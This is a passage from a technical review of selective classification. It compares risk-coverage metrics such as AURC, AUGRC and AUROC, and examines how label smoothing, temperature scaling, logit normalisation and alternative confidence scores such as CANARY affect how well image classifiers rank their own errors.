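AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2.

The second term would remain even with a perfect ranking. A random confidence score gives an AUGRC of (1 − acc) / 2, so a classifier that is always wrong scores 1/2, the worst possible value. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always lowers AUGRC, which is not true of AURC.

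Suppose one classifier has the higher accuracy and another the higher AUROC.

| Accuracy | AUROC | First term | Second term | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.0071 | 0.0013 | 0.0084 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.0072 | 0.0050 | 0.0122 |

Averaged over all coverages, the first classifier leaves 84 undetected errors per 10,000 inputs and the second leaves 122. The first terms are almost equal despite the large difference in AUROC, because the second classifier is less accurate and so has nearly twice as many pairs of an error and a correct prediction to rank. It would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to match the first classifier's average of 84.

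The formula gives 0.057 for ConfidNet and 0.053 for Monte Carlo dropout, so ConfidNet lets through about 8% more errors, averaged over all coverages. AURC and AUGRC rank the two methods the same way here, so the conclusion doesn't depend on how much weight confident errors get.

AURC and AUGRC rank confidence scores differently often enough to matter. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets by both measures, averaging the ranks over 500 resampled test sets. The top three differed on five of the six datasets. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the Deep Gamblers score ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC. These differences are too stable to be explained by the choice of test images. They show that the measure affects which method looks best, but the case for AUGRC rests on the argument about weights.

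AUGRC is also limited because it counts all coverages equally, including very low ones at which few people would run a system. Traub and colleagues suggest computing a partial AUGRC over the relevant range for applications where some coverages are unacceptable.

### The case for keeping AUROC

Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers with very different accuracies to find out which designs and training methods produce informative confidence scores. Any measure that includes accuracy would have mixed the quality of the scores with the number of errors. If AURC improves after a change in training, the reason may be better ranking or fewer errors.

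Galil and colleagues illustrate this with the two stock-market classifiers. Model A, which is accurate but can't rank its errors, has an AURC of 0.05. Model B, which is usually wrong but ranks its errors perfectly, has an AURC of 0.23 by the approximation of Geifman and colleagues (Galil and colleagues print 0.12). Model A also has a far better AUGRC, 0.025 against 0.18. Of the three measures, only AUROC shows that Model B ranks its errors better.

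This is consistent with the warning from Ashukha and colleagues. AUROC measures how well each classifier's score separates that classifier's own errors from its correct predictions, which can be worth knowing for its own sake. The mistake is to conclude that the classifier with the higher AUROC leaves fewer errors, or that its scoring method would work better on another classifier.

When two scores rank the predictions of one fixed classifier, accuracy is the same for both. The formula then makes AUGRC a decreasing linear function of AUROC, so the two measures put the scores in the same order. Someone testing post-hoc methods, which change the score but not the predictions, can therefore use AUROC instead of AUGRC without changing the ranking. AURC may still order the scores differently because it gives extra weight to confident errors.

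### Choosing a measure

If two systems' risk-coverage curves cross, which one is better depends on the user's requirements, so no area metric can decide between them. Galil and colleagues compare EfficientNet-V2-XL with ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer. EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher accuracy and better AURC, but it doesn't exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage. The transformer exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%. The transformer is therefore the better choice for a user who needs 95% accuracy, while EfficientNet-V2-XL is better for one who can't reject any inputs.

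When the operating point is known, performance at that point matters more than any average over operating points. Jürgens and colleagues report coverage at a range of target error rates, and Gogulapati reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% alongside AUROC and AURC.

When a system combines two scores, the choice of thresholds can also make it look better than it is. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to such systems and to test sets that include out-of-distribution inputs. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, and the extended measure uses the pair with the lowest risk. The result can never be worse than with one score, and the paper calls it an optimistic bound. A real system would have to choose its thresholds before seeing the test labels.

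| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which score best ranks the errors of one fixed classifier? | AUROC |
| What share of the rejected predictions will be errors? | Precision at the chosen threshold |
| Which system makes fewer errors on the inputs it keeps, if reviewers can handle a fixed share? | Selective risk at that coverage |
| Which system can keep more inputs within an error limit? | Coverage at that limit |
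| Which system leaves fewer undetected errors, if the threshold is still unknown? | AUGRC |
| Which system is safer if users will rely only on its most confident predictions? | AURC over the relevant coverages |
| Can users read the scores as probabilities? | Calibration error |

Readers can calculate AUGRC from a paper's reported accuracy and AUROC, but they need the individual scores, or at least the full curve, to calculate AURC or selective risk at a given coverage.

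## Checking how well a given classifier ranks its errors

A low calibration error doesn't show that a classifier ranks its errors well. In Galil and colleagues' stock-market example, the perfectly calibrated Model A has an AUROC of only 0.5, while Model B has an AUROC of 1 despite a calibration error of 0.4.

Model B's poor calibration is also much easier to fix. Replacing its confidence of 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 makes it perfectly calibrated and keeps its predictions in the same order. Model A gives every prediction the same score, so no such replacement can separate its errors from its correct predictions.

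### Rankings of 523 ImageNet classifiers

Galil and colleagues measured the AUROC of MSP for 523 trained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. The values ran from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. (When psychologists ask people how sure they are of their own answers, the AUROC is typically between 0.60 and 0.75, although the tasks are different.)

Accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated across all 523 classifiers, with a Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1, of 0.03. Within families of similar networks the correlation was often strong, but its direction varied. It was 0.84 among 31 vision transformers, so the more accurate ones tended to have a higher AUROC, but −0.70 among 15 versions of EfficientNet-V2, where the more accurate versions tended to rank their errors worse.

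Calibration was a better guide to how well a classifier ranks its errors, but still an unreliable one. Across all the classifiers, a higher AUROC tended to go with a lower calibration error, but among 28 XCiT transformers, those with a higher AUROC were usually worse calibrated.

These differences greatly affect how well rejection works. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% at 80% coverage, while EfficientNet-V2-XL did not reach 95% at any coverage. Their accuracy without rejection does little to predict this gap. Cattelan and Silva measured 85.6% for EfficientNet-V2-XL and 87.1% for ViT-L/16-384, the transformer with the highest AUROC in the study. Of the 523 classifiers, only vision transformers could keep more than 30% of the images at 99% accuracy.

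The architecture alone does not explain this success, since other vision transformers did much worse. Galil and colleagues compared three training recipes that produced excellent rankings with four that did not. They ruled out pretraining, the choice of optimiser and elaborate image augmentation as explanations, which left batch size, the number of images the network processes per training step. All three successful recipes used 4,096 and the others used 2,048 or fewer. But their table of settings shows at least two other differences that could explain the results. The successful recipes all used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and the other four did not. Only those four used CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. Because the seven recipes differ in so many ways, comparing them can't show which setting matters.

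Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether they used a given training method. Distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), almost always raised AUROC and had the largest median gain of the training methods they compared. They could not explain why it helped even when the teacher ranked errors much worse than the student.

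### Training methods that damage the ranking

Several popular training methods make networks less confident, which often improves calibration. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so a blended image might be labelled 70% cat and 30% dog. Label smoothing takes a little probability away from the labelled class and shares it equally among all classes. Focal loss gives less weight to training images that the network already classifies confidently.

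Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether calibration methods also help to detect errors. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with three runs for each method, and measured the AUROC of MSP.

| Network | Standard training | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.819 | 0.907 |
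| WideResNet | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.919 |
| DenseNet | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.923 |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.860 | 0.913 |

Standard training had the highest AUROC in every row, and label smoothing had the lowest. But calibration improved. For ResNet110, the calibration error fell from 4.1% to 3.0% with mixup and to 1.6% with focal loss.

The losses were smaller on CIFAR-100, and a lower AUROC did not always make the whole system worse. With mixup, WideResNet's AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.878 to 0.875, but its AURC improved from 0.0520 to 0.0505 because the network made fewer errors.

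Label smoothing lowered ResNet110's AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 0.09, but a threshold that kept 95% of correct predictions still kept 45% of errors, the same as with standard training. The ranking must therefore have worsened at stricter thresholds, where a user rejects many predictions to keep only the safest. A test at only the lenient threshold would have missed the decline.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to lower confidence on correct predictions, which makes the scores of correct predictions and errors overlap more. They propose training methods that look for flat minima, settings of the network's weights around which small changes barely raise the loss. They reason that a correct prediction with a wide margin should survive small changes to the weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, report that many methods for detecting out-of-distribution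 inputs also tend to make errors harder to detect. They also report that flat minima improve error detection on ordinary data, on data with rare classes and under distribution shift. One of the three successful transformer recipes in the study of 523 classifiers used an optimiser that looks for flat minima, which is consistent with the idea but does not prove it.

### How label smoothing changes the logits

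Lower confidence does not by itself damage a ranking. If every prediction lost confidence in step, the order would stay the same. Label smoothing even seems designed to have this harmless effect. With smoothing strength α and K classes, the target for each class changes from t to

(1 − α)t + α/K.

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. A network that matched the smoothed posteriors exactly would rank its predictions in the same order as it would without smoothing, because the formula is increasing in t.

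In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Guoxuan Xia and colleagues locate the damage in the way training treats inputs that the network has not fitted well. For a single training input, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − tₖ, the softmax probability minus the target. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its slope. Smoothing the target adds this to the slope:

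αtₖ − α/K

The term α/K is the same for every class, and equal changes to all logits don't affect the softmax output. The only net effect is therefore an extra downward push of size α on the logit of the labelled class.

If the network's prediction is correct, this push falls on the predicted class and lowers its confidence. If the prediction is wrong, the predicted class escapes the push, which falls on the true class instead. That weakens a competitor of the wrong answer. When the label varies between similar inputs, the average push on the predicted class is

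α × (1 − probability of error).

Suppose two predictions have the same MSP but error probabilities of 5% and 40%. With α = 0.1, the average pushes from smoothing are 0.095 and 0.060, respectively. The more reliable prediction loses more confidence, so smoothing tends to move it below the less reliable one.

This derivation describes the forces on the logits during training, not their final values, so it needs experimental support. Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They varied only the smoothing strength and did not use mixup or CutMix. Smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate at full coverage, but it raised selective risk at low coverage, and stronger smoothing did more harm. To meet a target error rate of 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed networks had to reject almost all their predictions.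 In one street scene, both the standard and the smoothed network mistook pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident in the mistake.

The logits also matched the derivation's prediction. In the smoothed networks, errors had larger top logits than correct predictions with similar MSPs. In the standard ResNet-50, the two groups had similar top logits.

If poor fit is the problem, smoothing should do the most harm on inputs unlike the training data. Xia and colleagues tested this by adding about 51,000 sketches of the same classes to 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the number of errors among the 9,088 predictions that each network kept at 10% coverage.

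| Smoothing strength α | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | Transformer, photographs | Transformer, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 90 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 158 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 196 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 254 | 294 |

With the strongest smoothing, errors were almost three times as common on photographs as without smoothing, and more than eight times as common on sketches. The increase on sketches was partly because the smoothed networks kept more of them, but the error rate among the sketches that ResNet-50 kept also rose, from 6% to 27%. The effect was weaker on small tables of customer data, which Xia and colleagues attribute to such data being easier to fit.

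Many published networks may have this problem. Xia and colleagues found label smoothing in the public training code of EfficientNet-V2, ConvNeXt, Swin and other networks that rank errors poorly for their accuracy. Some of the papers that introduced such networks don't mention it. Galil and colleagues list label smoothing for all three successful transformer recipes, which seems to be contrary evidence, but Xia and colleagues could not confirm its use from the original papers and code.

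### Temperature scaling

A user who can't retrain a network can still change how its logits become a score. One way is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T, the temperature, before softmax.

With two classes, the MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits, so changing T never changes the order of predictions. With three or more classes, changing T can change the order, as these two four-class inputs show.

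| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −10, −10 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.711 | 0.948 |

In the top row, the predicted class has one strong competing class, whose logit is 1 lower. In the bottom row, it has three weaker ones, each with a logit 2 lower. At T = 1, the three weaker classes have a larger combined softmax weight than the strong one (3 × exp(−2) = 0.406 versus exp(−1) = 0.368), so the bottom row has lower confidence. Halving the temperature doubles the logit gaps. The three weaker classes then have a combined weight of only 3 × exp(−4) = 0.055, versus exp(−2) = 0.135 for the strong one, so the top row has lower confidence. The order reverses at T = 1/ln 3, or about 0.91.

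Cattelan and Silva show that, as the temperature T falls towards zero, ranking predictions by softmax confidence approaches ranking them by the gap between their two largest logits. At a low temperature, the score therefore depends mainly on the strongest competing class and very little on the many weaker ones.

Studies appear to disagree on whether the new order is better. Galil and colleagues chose T on 5,000 images to minimise the negative log-likelihood, the usual criterion for calibration, and found that this raised AUROC for most of their ImageNet networks. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found that it hardly helped, even when they chose the temperature on the test set. The size of T probably explains the difference. Among the networks Galil and colleagues tested, those with a temperature below 1 tended to gain AUROC, and those with a temperature above 1 tended to lose it. Networks with standard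 training are often overconfident, so calibrating them requires a temperature above 1, which would make a gain in AUROC unlikely.

The improvement also depends on what the temperature is chosen to optimise. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, Cattelan and Silva found that a temperature chosen for calibration reduced normalised AURC (0 for a perfect ranking, 1 for a random one) from 0.440 to 0.351. A temperature chosen to minimise AURC reduced it to 0.196.

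### Logit normalisation

Cattelan and Silva obtained their best results with a score that leaves out softmax altogether. It subtracts the mean m of the logits from each of them, then divides the largest result by a measure of their overall size called the p-norm:

score = (z_max − m) / (|z₁ − m|ᵖ + … + |zₙ − m|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The user tries whole numbers for p, for example 0 to 10, and keeps the one with the lowest AURC on labelled validation data. For most of the ImageNet networks that benefited, the best value was 5 or 6. A large p has much the same effect as a low temperature, because raising numbers to a high power makes the largest ones dominate the sum.

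Two invented inputs to a network with 1,000 classes illustrate the difference the score makes. In both, every logit is 0 except those of the top two classes.

| Largest logit | Second-largest logit | MSP | Normalised score, p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0.680 | 0.958 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 0.687 | 0.898 |

MSP ranks the input with the larger logits slightly higher, although that input's second most likely class has a probability of 31%, compared with only 9% for the other input. The other input's MSP is low because softmax spreads a further 23% over the remaining 998 classes, each with a probability near zero. Those classes barely affect the normalised score, which ranks the other input clearly first.

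The example fits Xia and colleagues' explanation of why normalisation helps. For a given MSP, the normalised score is lower when the largest logit is higher. In a network trained with label smoothing, a high largest logit at a given MSP is a sign of error, so normalisation moves errors down the ranking. With standard training, the largest logit adds little information beyond the MSP, so normalisation has little to correct.

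Cattelan and Silva tested more than 20 post-hoc methods on 84 ImageNet classifiers. They tuned on 5,000 images and tested on 45,000, and repeated this with ten random splits. The table gives some results for EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose MSP had the lowest AUROC in the study of 523 classifiers.

| Confidence score | Normalised AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.773 |
| MSP with T chosen for calibration | 0.351 | 0.811 |
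| MSP with T chosen for AURC | 0.196 | 0.861 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.860 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.874 |

With normalisation, this network could reach a 2% error rate at 55% coverage, but with MSP it could not reach that rate at any coverage. Scoring confidence by the gap between the two largest logits gave most of the improvement and needs no tuning, so it is a useful first check.

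Normalised AURC improved by more than 0.01 for 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the other 26, none of the methods improved it by a worthwhile amount, and some made it worse. On VGG16, an older network, the largest normalised logit raised it from 0.184 to 0.202. Cattelan and Silva therefore advise keeping MSP unless the alternative beats it on the validation data. When they followed this rule, the 84 classifiers fell in almost the same order by AURC as by accuracy. Much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and good ranking had come from the confidence score rather than the networks' predictions.

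The method needs little labelled data because it has only one number to tune. In tests with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, fewer than 500 labelled images, less than one for every two classes, were enough for nearly the best result. But the normalised score is not a probability, so the user also has to use labelled data to set its threshold.

### Underconfidence as a warning sign

Cattelan and Silva found that networks that gave many predictions an MSP above 0.999 usually ranked their errors well even before normalisation. Networks that seldom did so ranked their errors less well and gained most from normalisation, after which their scores were concentrated near the top of the scale. EfficientNet-V2-XL was right more often than its MSPs implied, so it was underconfident. These results contradicted the researchers' expectation that overconfidence caused poor rankings and that normalisation worked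 by reducing it.

They propose that an underconfident network leaves too much probability on the least likely classes. A low temperature, the gap between the top two logits and a high p all give less weight to those classes, which would explain why the same networks benefit from all three.

Calibration improved the ranking of errors only about half as much as the largest normalised logit did. Temperatures chosen for calibration reduced the average calibration error from 0.131 to 0.030, but their average gain in normalised AURC was 0.037, compared with 0.069 for the largest normalised logit.

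Xia and colleagues consider underconfidence an incomplete explanation. A network can be underconfident about everything and still rank perfectly. Model B, for example, ranks perfectly despite being underconfident in its correct predictions. The explanation must involve something that affects correct and wrong predictions differently, as the uneven push from label smoothing does. Their experiment is also stronger because they compared networks that differed only in smoothing, whereas the 84 classifiers differ in many ways besides their confidence. Normalisation greatly improved the smoothed networks and made little difference to the standard ones.

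Label smoothing is therefore a likely cause of both underconfidence and poor ranking, but probably not the only one. Xia and colleagues did not check the training of every network that normalisation improved, and mixup also harms ranking. Underconfidence is still a useful sign for a user who doesn't know how a network was trained, because it is easy to measure and suggests that a post-hoc repair may work.

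### A diagnostic routine

A user who has a trained classifier and its logits can check the ranking as follows.

1. Split the held-out labelled inputs into three sets, one for tuning the score, one for setting the threshold and one for the final test.
2. On the tuning set, compute the AUROC of MSP from the log-odds, so that rounding doesn't create ties. Compare it with values for other networks on the same task. For ImageNet, 0.85 is typical and 0.77 is very poor.
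3. Plot selective risk against coverage and look at the low-coverage end. If the risk stops falling or rises there, inspect the most confident errors. Some of them may be wrong labels, which no score can fix.
4. Compare the average MSP with the accuracy. If the MSP is clearly lower, the network is underconfident and a repair is more likely to help.
5. Look for label smoothing, mixup and CutMix in the training code as well as in the paper. If retraining is possible, train once without them and compare selective risk at the coverage that matters, because accuracy may fall.
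6. Compute the gap between the two largest logits as an alternative score. Then try temperatures below 1 and whole-number values of p, choosing by AUROC or AURC instead of calibration error. Include the unchanged MSP among the candidates.
7. Compare the winner with MSP on the test set, resampling the same predictions for both scores. Keep MSP if the gain is negligible or could easily be due to chance.
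8. Set the threshold for the chosen score on the set reserved for it. A threshold that was right for MSP has no meaning for a normalised logit, and even a change of temperature moves it.

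## Deciding whether another score does better

Researchers have proposed many replacements for MSP. Some, such as temperature scaling and logit normalisation, recombine numbers that the classifier already outputs. Others run several networks, train an extra network to recognise errors, or use the features, which are the numbers in the layer just before the logits.

| Score | Information it uses | Extra work |
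|---|---|---|
| Entropy, logit gap, DOCTOR | One softmax output or set of logits | Almost none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Many runs of one network with random parts switched off | Slower predictions |
| Ensemble | Several separately trained networks | More training, slower predictions |
| ConfidNet | Features, read by a second network | Training the second network |
| Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, TrustScore | Distances between features | Summarising or storing the training features |

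### Other functions of the softmax output

Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, is low when one class has nearly all the probability. DOCTOR is a pair of scores. The first rates the risk of error as (1 − g) / g, where g = Σ pₖ², and ranks inputs in the same order as the Gini index, 1 − g. The second replaces g with MSP, so it ranks inputs exactly as MSP does and has the same AUROC.

Entropy, the Gini index and the gap between the logits also rank predictions in the same order as MSP when there are only two classes, because one probability determines the other. The rankings can differ with three or more classes.

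| Softmax output | MSP | Sum of squares | Entropy | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.48, 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

MSP and the logit gap rank the bottom prediction as safer, while entropy and the Gini index, which uses the sum of squares, rank the top one as safer. If these outputs were true posteriors, the top prediction would be right 52% of the time and the bottom one 60%, so MSP would rank them correctly. Entropy and the Gini index also depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, which doesn't affect whether the chosen class is right. They can beat MSP only if the softmax probabilities are wrong in a way that this extra information corrects.

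Two more scores, the maximum logit and the energy (log Σ exp(zₖ)), depend on the overall level of the logits, which does not affect softmax probabilities. Researchers use them mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Repeated and combined predictions

For both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, the score is usually the MSP of an averaged softmax output. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes dropout at prediction time as drawing random sub-networks from the full model, whereas an ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different starting points.

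Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20. The average is 0.70, so the third network's disagreement lowers the confidence. Averaging doesn't help if all three give a high probability to the same wrong class.

Averaging an ensemble's predictions can also change the predicted class, and it often makes the classifier more accurate. An ensemble can therefore leave fewer errors undetected even if its score is no better at separating errors from correct predictions.

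### Networks trained to recognise errors

For a correct prediction, the true-class probability that ConfidNet estimates is the MSP. For a wrong one, it can't exceed 0.5, because the predicted class has at least as high a probability. A true-class probability above 0.5 therefore guarantees that the prediction is correct. But the true class is unknown in use, so a second network has to estimate its probability from the features. This network has few errors to learn from, because classifiers make few on their training data.

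Other methods train the classifier and the rejection rule together. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *SelectiveNet* (2019) has an extra output, called a selection head, and keeps a prediction only if this output is above 0.5. Like Deep Gamblers, *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) has an abstention output, and it guides training with a running average of the network's own predictions.

At 90% coverage on CIFAR-10, *Self-Adaptive Training* reports selective risks of 1.9% for its own method, 2.2% for Deep Gamblers, 2.4% for SelectiveNet and 2.9% for MSP on an ordinary network. Its advantage over MSP may partly reflect a more accurate classifier, since its error rate without any rejection was 6.1%, against 6.8% for the ordinary network.

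Feng, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) that such gains come from training a better classifier, not from the rejection output. They kept the trained classifiers, selected predictions by the classification scores instead, and reported better results at all coverages on all their datasets.

The error rates in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) give this weaker support. On one dataset, with a target coverage of 90%, switching to MSP lowered selective risk from 7.3% to 6.7% for Self-Adaptive Training and from 7.1% to 6.8% for SelectiveNet. An ordinary network with MSP had a selective risk of 6.4%. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.5 percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance.

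### Distances between features

A network turns each input into a list of features (768 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16) and computes the logits from that list. Inputs of the same class usually have similar features. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from a new input's features to the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Nearest-neighbour scores use the distance to individual training examples.

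These scores detect unusual inputs, which are not always the ones a classifier gets wrong. A photograph of a fox-like cat may lie between the cat and fox averages and close to both, so its distance to the nearest average is small even though the prediction could easily be wrong. TrustScore handles this case by dividing the distance to the nearest example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class.

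Adding a distance to MSP can make error detection worse. Gogulapati measured each CIFAR-10 photograph's distance to the average features of its predicted class. This distance had an AUROC of 0.822, against 0.923 for MSP. A logistic regression that combined MSP, entropy and the distance reached 0.881. With 250 validation photographs, no threshold on the combined score could guarantee a selective risk below 5%, whereas a threshold on MSP could do so at 71% coverage.

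One reason may be that the regression was fitted to predict errors, not to rank them, and had only 76 errors to learn from. It also used the raw MSP, which hardly varies among confident predictions, so the distance probably had too much influence on how those predictions were ranked.

### Two broad benchmarks

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark because the groups of researchers studying error detection, unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty had rarely tested their methods against each other. It covers six image datasets, with ordinary test images, distorted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for convolutional networks on ordinary test images, and lower values are better.

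| Dataset | MSP | MSP with dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers' own score | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wild animals) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 90.2 |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs in broad classes) | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 6.38 |
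| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 5.49 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method they tested beats the softmax baselines across realistic kinds of failure. MSP with dropout, which they count as one of these baselines, did best among the scores in the table on every dataset except CAMELYON. ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers both did better there, though results varied so much between training runs that the researchers trained ten networks instead of the usual five. On slides that differed from the training data, the AURC of Deep Gamblers' own score rose to 218, compared with 143 for MSP.

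The benchmark also fits the argument of Feng and colleagues. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced Deep Gamblers' own score with MSP and dropout, AURC improved on five of the six datasets, falling from 89.8 to 66.3 on CIFAR-100, for example. An ordinary network with dropout had an AURC of 67.0 on CIFAR-100, so Deep Gamblers' special training added little.

Dropout was less reliable for vision transformers. It lowered AURC on ordinary test images for five of the six datasets, but raised it from 86.1 to 113 on iWildCam. It also raised AURC from 9.8 to 18.2 on distorted CIFAR-10 images and from 62.5 to 304 on the shifted tissue slides. The Mahalanobis score, which Jaeger and colleagues tested only on the transformers, was worse than MSP on all six ordinary test sets. It beat MSP mainly on images from unknown classes.

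Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, reached a similar conclusion after testing nine scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, retina photographs and breast ultrasound scans. They used AUROC to assess the ranking of errors separately from accuracy. They also trained every network with dropout, even when they switched it off at prediction time, so that differences in training would not affect the comparison between MSP and Monte Carlo dropout.

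No score beat MSP consistently. A repeat of the test with two other network designs and the scores that need less computation gave the same result. TrustScore did well on some datasets but did clearly worse than MSP on pneumonia X-rays and images of kidney cells, where the features of different classes overlapped more.

Ensembles of three networks were more accurate than single networks on every dataset. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.1% on abdominal scans and from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells. But the ensembles didn't consistently rank their errors better. Bernhardt and colleagues also warn that MSP does well only relative to the other scores, since every score still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets at a threshold that rejected 20% of correct predictions.

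### CANARY

By October 2026, there was a wider range of alternative scores, but most still did worse than MSP. Shin and Kim compared MSP with 19 other scores, including their own, CANARY, on five ImageNet classifiers. They ran 77 tests on each classifier: 15 kinds of image distortion at five strengths, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, and a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the classifiers.

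| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| DOCTOR | 0.851 | 0.852 | 0.829 |
| Maximum logit | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.807 on ConvNeXt-B but was worse than chance on ViT-B/16. A user who chose it because it had worked on one network could get very poor results on another.

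Shin and Kim begin their case for adding a distance to MSP by noting that two inputs can have the same MSP and quite different features. A small change to the features affects MSP only to the extent that it moves them in the direction in which MSP rises fastest. ViT-B/16 features have 768 dimensions, so a small change in any of the 767 directions perpendicular to that one has almost no effect on MSP.

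Any smooth score that gives one number per input has the same property, including the true probability of error, which would be the ideal score. The argument therefore doesn't show that MSP misses anything useful. Shin and Kim accept that it is only a first step and that experiments are needed to find which of the ignored information helps.

In their experiments, measuring the distance to examples of the predicted class, rather than to all examples, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone. When they combined the distance with MSP, the gain was only about 0.2 points. This suggests that the class-specific distance mostly added information about how clearly the input belonged to one class, which MSP already measures.

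CANARY therefore removes the main directions of variation before it measures distance:

1. Collect the features of all correctly classified training images and find the 512 directions in which they vary most.
2. Remove those directions from the features. For ViT-B/16, 256 dimensions remain, called the residual.
3. For a new input, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest one among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
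4. Convert the distance into s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert MSP into s_m, its percentile among the same images. A high value of either suggests a correct prediction.
5. Compute w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, choosing the weight w on undistorted validation images.

The best weight ranged from 0.95 for classifiers whose MSP already ranked errors well to 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4. Suppose an input has a median MSP (s_m = 0.5) but an unusually large distance (s_r = 0.05). With w = 0.70, CANARY ranks it the same as an input with a median distance and an MSP at the 19th percentile. With w = 0.95, the equivalent MSP is at the 44th percentile, so the distance has little effect.

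CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of the 385 tests by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC, and its largest loss was 0.0002 AUROC. These tests are far from independent, since 375 of them use distorted versions of the same photographs. The average gains in the table are small, from 0.001 to 0.009. For EfficientNet-B4, where the gain was largest, AUGRC fell from 0.155 to 0.153, or about two fewer undetected errors per 1,000 inputs, averaged over all coverages.

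The gain was larger for classifiers with a lower MSP AUROC on ordinary images. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning. The version with an MSP AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.001 under shift, and the one with 0.865 gained 0.004. A user can therefore use ordinary validation data to estimate whether CANARY is worth trying.

Other scores sometimes did better than CANARY. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, a score that measures how far the features are from the boundaries between classes had an AUROC of 0.801, against 0.796 for CANARY and 0.792 for MSP. But on the ImageNet classifiers, that score's AUROC was as much as 0.066 below MSP's. CANARY also can't detect a confident error whose features are typical of the wrong class.

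More importantly, the 20 scores don't include the normalised logit or the gap between the top two logits. These had already brought large improvements for classifiers whose MSP ranks predictions poorly, so part of CANARY's gain may be available without storing training features.

### Results that favour other scores

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, report much larger gains over MSP. Their starting point is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. Let p_c(x) be the density of input x among the classifier's correct predictions, and p_w(x) its density among the wrong ones. For any given rate of false alarms, the system misses the fewest errors if it ranks inputs by the ratio

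p_c(x) / p_w(x).

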